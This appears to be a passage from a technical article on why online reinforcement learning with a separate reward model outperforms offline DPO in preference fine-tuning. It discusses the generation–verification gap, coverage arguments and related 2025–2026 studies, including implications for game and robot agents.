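Online training beat offline training by about six points at both sizes. It also improved the smaller offline policy by almost ten points without new human labels, whereas a second pass through the old comparisons added only 2.5. Online training still did better when the team left out GPT-4o and measured how well the policies met the original training objective.

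The experiment is "online" only in a weak sense, because the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before the new training began. It therefore tests a reward model combined with a single batch of the policy's own samples. Preference fine-tuning in *Bleeding Edge* also combined a reward model with a single batch of the agent's own rollouts, but the agent imitated the best rollouts instead of learning from pairs.

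### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap. The simplest is that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. The researchers object that, with unlimited computation, one could calculate the best policy from the reward model without any samples. But samples could still be useful in practice, where computation is limited.

The gap might also arise because offline training fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy. But adding a KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap in earlier work, and both routes in this experiment used the same form of regularisation.

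Online training may make the best policy easier to find. Redundant information can save computation, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the solution. When the team nearly tripled the number of training posts by adding posts with model-ranked summaries, the win rate barely rose. This suggests that more redundant samples add little, though the first batch may already have provided most of the benefit.

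The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, and a reward model might make better use of such varied data. To test this, the team made a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. On this dataset, online training from the fine-tuned model did about as well as offline training. Online training still improved the offline DPO policy, so varied data can't explain the whole gap. But the result also suggests that much of online training's benefit disappears when the original comparisons come from the policy's own samples.

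The fifth explanation is that separate reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. In the experiments, they did pick better summaries from large batches of samples. But they also predicted human choices better on familiar data, so the two kinds of model must differ in a more basic way.

### Why judging may be easier to learn than acting

Swamy and colleagues favour the sixth explanation, that a good judge is simpler to learn than a good policy. Computer scientists call this a generation–verification gap. In the paper's maze example, a reward model can learn what counts as success from just some paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, labelled as better than anything else. Learning a policy from comparisons requires examples that show the best direction in every cell.

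The same difference appears in the mathematics. With the entropy bonus, the policy's preference for an action depends on every way the attempt could continue:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \log \sum_{\tau \text{ from } s,a} e^{r(\tau)}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q^*(s,a)}$$

In a maze of 100 cells, the reward $r$ depends on whether the path reached the goal legally, while $Q^*$ has to encode up to 100 correct turns. Reinforcement learning calculates those turns from the reward, so the comparisons don't have to supply them.

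The theorem assumed that the two networks can represent the same functions, so it is less obvious why one should be easier to train. Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions than complex ones. The longer route first finds a simple reward and then considers only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while direct training has to search among all policies. The advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons, so in the version published in 2026 they describe the benefit as needing less data.

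Some of their evidence comes from varying the size of the reward model. They had policies write many summaries and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one worked no better. The policies did improve with size, as the table shows.

The team also predicted that the gap would disappear if judging became as hard as acting. They tested this in two ways:

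- In one test, models wrote summaries of only two words, which leaves almost no later steps to plan for. Online training improved the offline policy by about one percentage point at most.
- In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. To judge perfectly, a reward model would have to store the human summaries, and a model that had stored them could simply write them out. Online training brought no improvement.

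These results are better evidence than the process of elimination, because the hypothesis could have failed either test. But all the experiments involved summarising forum posts. The team also trained models by both routes on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset, and the gap stayed about the same. That is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't show the gap closing as data becomes plentiful.

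### Later work on the explanation

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reason why policies judge worse than separate reward models. The paper proves that a policy can learn to judge correct answers without learning to produce them. For the policy's DPO score to separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin $\delta$, the probability of a correct answer need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so an answer that starts at one chance in a trillion could still have only about one chance in 45 million.

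They tested this on a puzzle where the goal is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A separate reward model identified the correct route in 98.0% of new pairs. A model trained with the DPO loss did so in 99.3% but never produced a correct route itself.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the wording of the training examples. In another experiment, they trained separate reward models and DPO models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then tested them on paraphrases. The separate reward models got every pair right, while the DPO models got about 2% right. When the subject changed instead of the wording, the DPO models did as well or better.

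This weakens one piece of Swamy and colleagues' evidence, since they had attributed the difference in accuracy to the difficulty of learning to act. It doesn't show that acting is as easy as judging. The route-finding model satisfied the DPO loss without learning to do the task, which shows that acting can be much harder than judging.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) supports the hypothesis but limits its scope. It examines which route is better when comparisons are unlimited but the network can't represent the ideal solution.

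| What the networks can represent | Better route |
|---|---|
| The ideal reward and the ideal policy | Equal |
| The ideal reward only | Separate reward model |
| The ideal policy only | DPO |
| Neither | Depends on the task and the networks |

In the second and third rows, the route shown is never worse than the other and is sometimes better. In the second row, even DPO with fresh samples can't always match it. In experiments with a small language model, the separate reward model did better when the team froze half the policy's layers, and DPO did better when the reward model was weak, as the theory predicts.

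A separate reward model may help when preference data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of the learned reward can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to $d/n$. They cite evidence that 4% to 8% of features matter in practice. With 1,000 features, that would make the reward model's error two to three times smaller, ignoring constant factors. The faster rate requires a search over sets of features that is impractical at scale, and the guarantee for the practical method is too weak to prove an advantage. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, however, separate reward models predicted preferences better than DPO when data was scarcer.

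Whether judging is easier than generating may also depend on the task. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that language models can pick out better creative writing than they produce in a single attempt, and that this advantage grows with model size. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one evaluation that found no such gap on factual questions and another that found that models were better at generating than verifying. However, it expresses doubt that the gap is absent for facts.

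### What fresh samples reveal

The earlier study *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives fresh samples a more direct role. It analyses coverage, a measure of how well the training data represent the behaviour a policy might adopt.

Suppose a reference agent goes left half the time and right half the time, and falls off a cliff once in a million attempts. People's preferences imply that it should go left 70% of the time and right 30%. A policy that goes left 63% of the time, goes right 27% and falls 10% has the same ratio of left to right as the 70/30 policy. If no comparison includes a fall, DPO gives both policies the same loss. A KL penalty measured on fresh rollouts is much larger for the policy that falls, because about one in ten of its rollouts is a fall. Its KL divergence from the reference is about 1.13, compared with 0.08 for the 70/30 policy.

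Song and colleagues bound how far each method falls short of the best policy:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le O\big(C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's samples, and $C$ is the largest factor by which a policy can raise the probability of any response. For DPO, $C$ has to cover every possible policy, but for online reinforcement learning it has to cover only policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, so it can be much smaller. This result assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping them.

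The team then added fresh samples to DPO, without labels from people or a reward model, and used them only to calculate the KL penalty. On the same summarisation task, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% for the smaller Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for the larger one. The policies also stayed closer to the reference policy. Fresh samples can therefore help without a reward model, but the method still did worse than PPO. The gain might be smaller against a better-tuned DPO baseline. Swamy and colleagues later reached 49.7% with plain DPO on the smaller model, although they used a different judge and trained the whole network.

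Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how fresh the samples need to be. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary chat requests, where a reward model scored them. For each task, they used the same source of reward in every training run and varied how often they replaced the policy generating the answers with the latest one.

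| Training | When the latest policy takes over | Correct maths answers | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Partly online DPO | every 100 updates (maths) or 10 (chat) | 58.9% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Partly online training matched fully online training, and both clearly beat offline training. The choice between the DPO loss and GRPO mattered much less. The size of the gain in chat is uncertain, because the reward model favoured long answers and the gap between offline and online DPO fell from 30 points to 22 with a different judge. These problems don't affect the maths results.

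Lanchantin and colleagues' "offline" version learned from a batch of the starting model's own answers, labelled by the reward source. Swamy and colleagues called nearly the same procedure "online". The two studies therefore tested different steps. Swamy and colleagues found a benefit from adding a reward model and one batch of samples, and Lanchantin and colleagues found a further benefit from replacing such a batch as the policy changes.

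### What carries over to agents

The information argument is weaker for agents, because a fresh rollout in a game shows how the game reacts, which the old comparisons may not show, whereas sampling from a language model reveals nothing new about its environment.

Live practice also lets agents learn to recover from mistakes. Swamy and colleagues don't count this benefit for language models, which normally can't delete what they have written. The equivalence theorem also fails when luck affects the outcome, because DPO then credits actions for good luck.

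For these reasons, the gap between online and offline training could well be larger for agents. Swamy and colleagues also predict this, because acting should be harder relative to judging in tasks that need more planning, but they didn't test it.

The *Bleeding Edge* experiment gives some idea of where a separate reward model and fresh rollouts would help. Its reward models needed few comparisons, so judging was easy. But going left was also easy for the agent, which already did so often, so DPO might have taught it to prefer the left pad about as well.

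The case for the longer route is stronger for the right pad. The training rollouts included almost no successes from the right-hand starting points, so DPO would have had very little to learn from there, whereas live training could add new successes. Jelley and colleagues also trained only a small part of the network, which resembles the case where Shi and colleagues' theory favours a separate reward model. But the comparisons already came from the agent's own rollouts, so another batch from the same agent would probably have added little. Any benefit from fresh rollouts would have to come from collecting them as the agent changed.

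A direct test would train two copies of an agent on the same comparisons, one with DPO and the other with a reward model and fresh rollouts. Jelley and colleagues used only the second method. The robot results are less direct. STARE-VLA did far better when its pipeline added PPO in the simulator, but this also gave the robot much more practice, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fresh rollouts and how much from extra training.

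In experiments with language models and robot policies, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, 2026) also reports that an agent forgets less of what it could already do when it learns a new task by reinforcement learning on fresh samples rather than by supervised fine-tuning. This is because, among the policies that solve the task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up far from it. The comparison was with imitation, though, so it doesn't show how DPO would have done.

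These benefits take longer to get with agents because their rollouts often run in real time. If each of the 600 updates in *Bleeding Edge* has to wait for 16 ten-second episodes from the latest agent, training takes at least 100 minutes, and using more than 16 machines doesn't shorten it. If the agent that plays changes only every 100 updates, 160 machines could collect all the episodes in about ten minutes.

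Lanchantin and colleagues suggest training agents partly online for a related reason. It lets the policy keep learning while long rollouts are still running. They showed that partly online training works with the DPO loss on text. Plain REINFORCE assumes that each rollout comes from the current policy, so developers who reuse older rollouts would need to correct for the difference between the policies or choose another loss.
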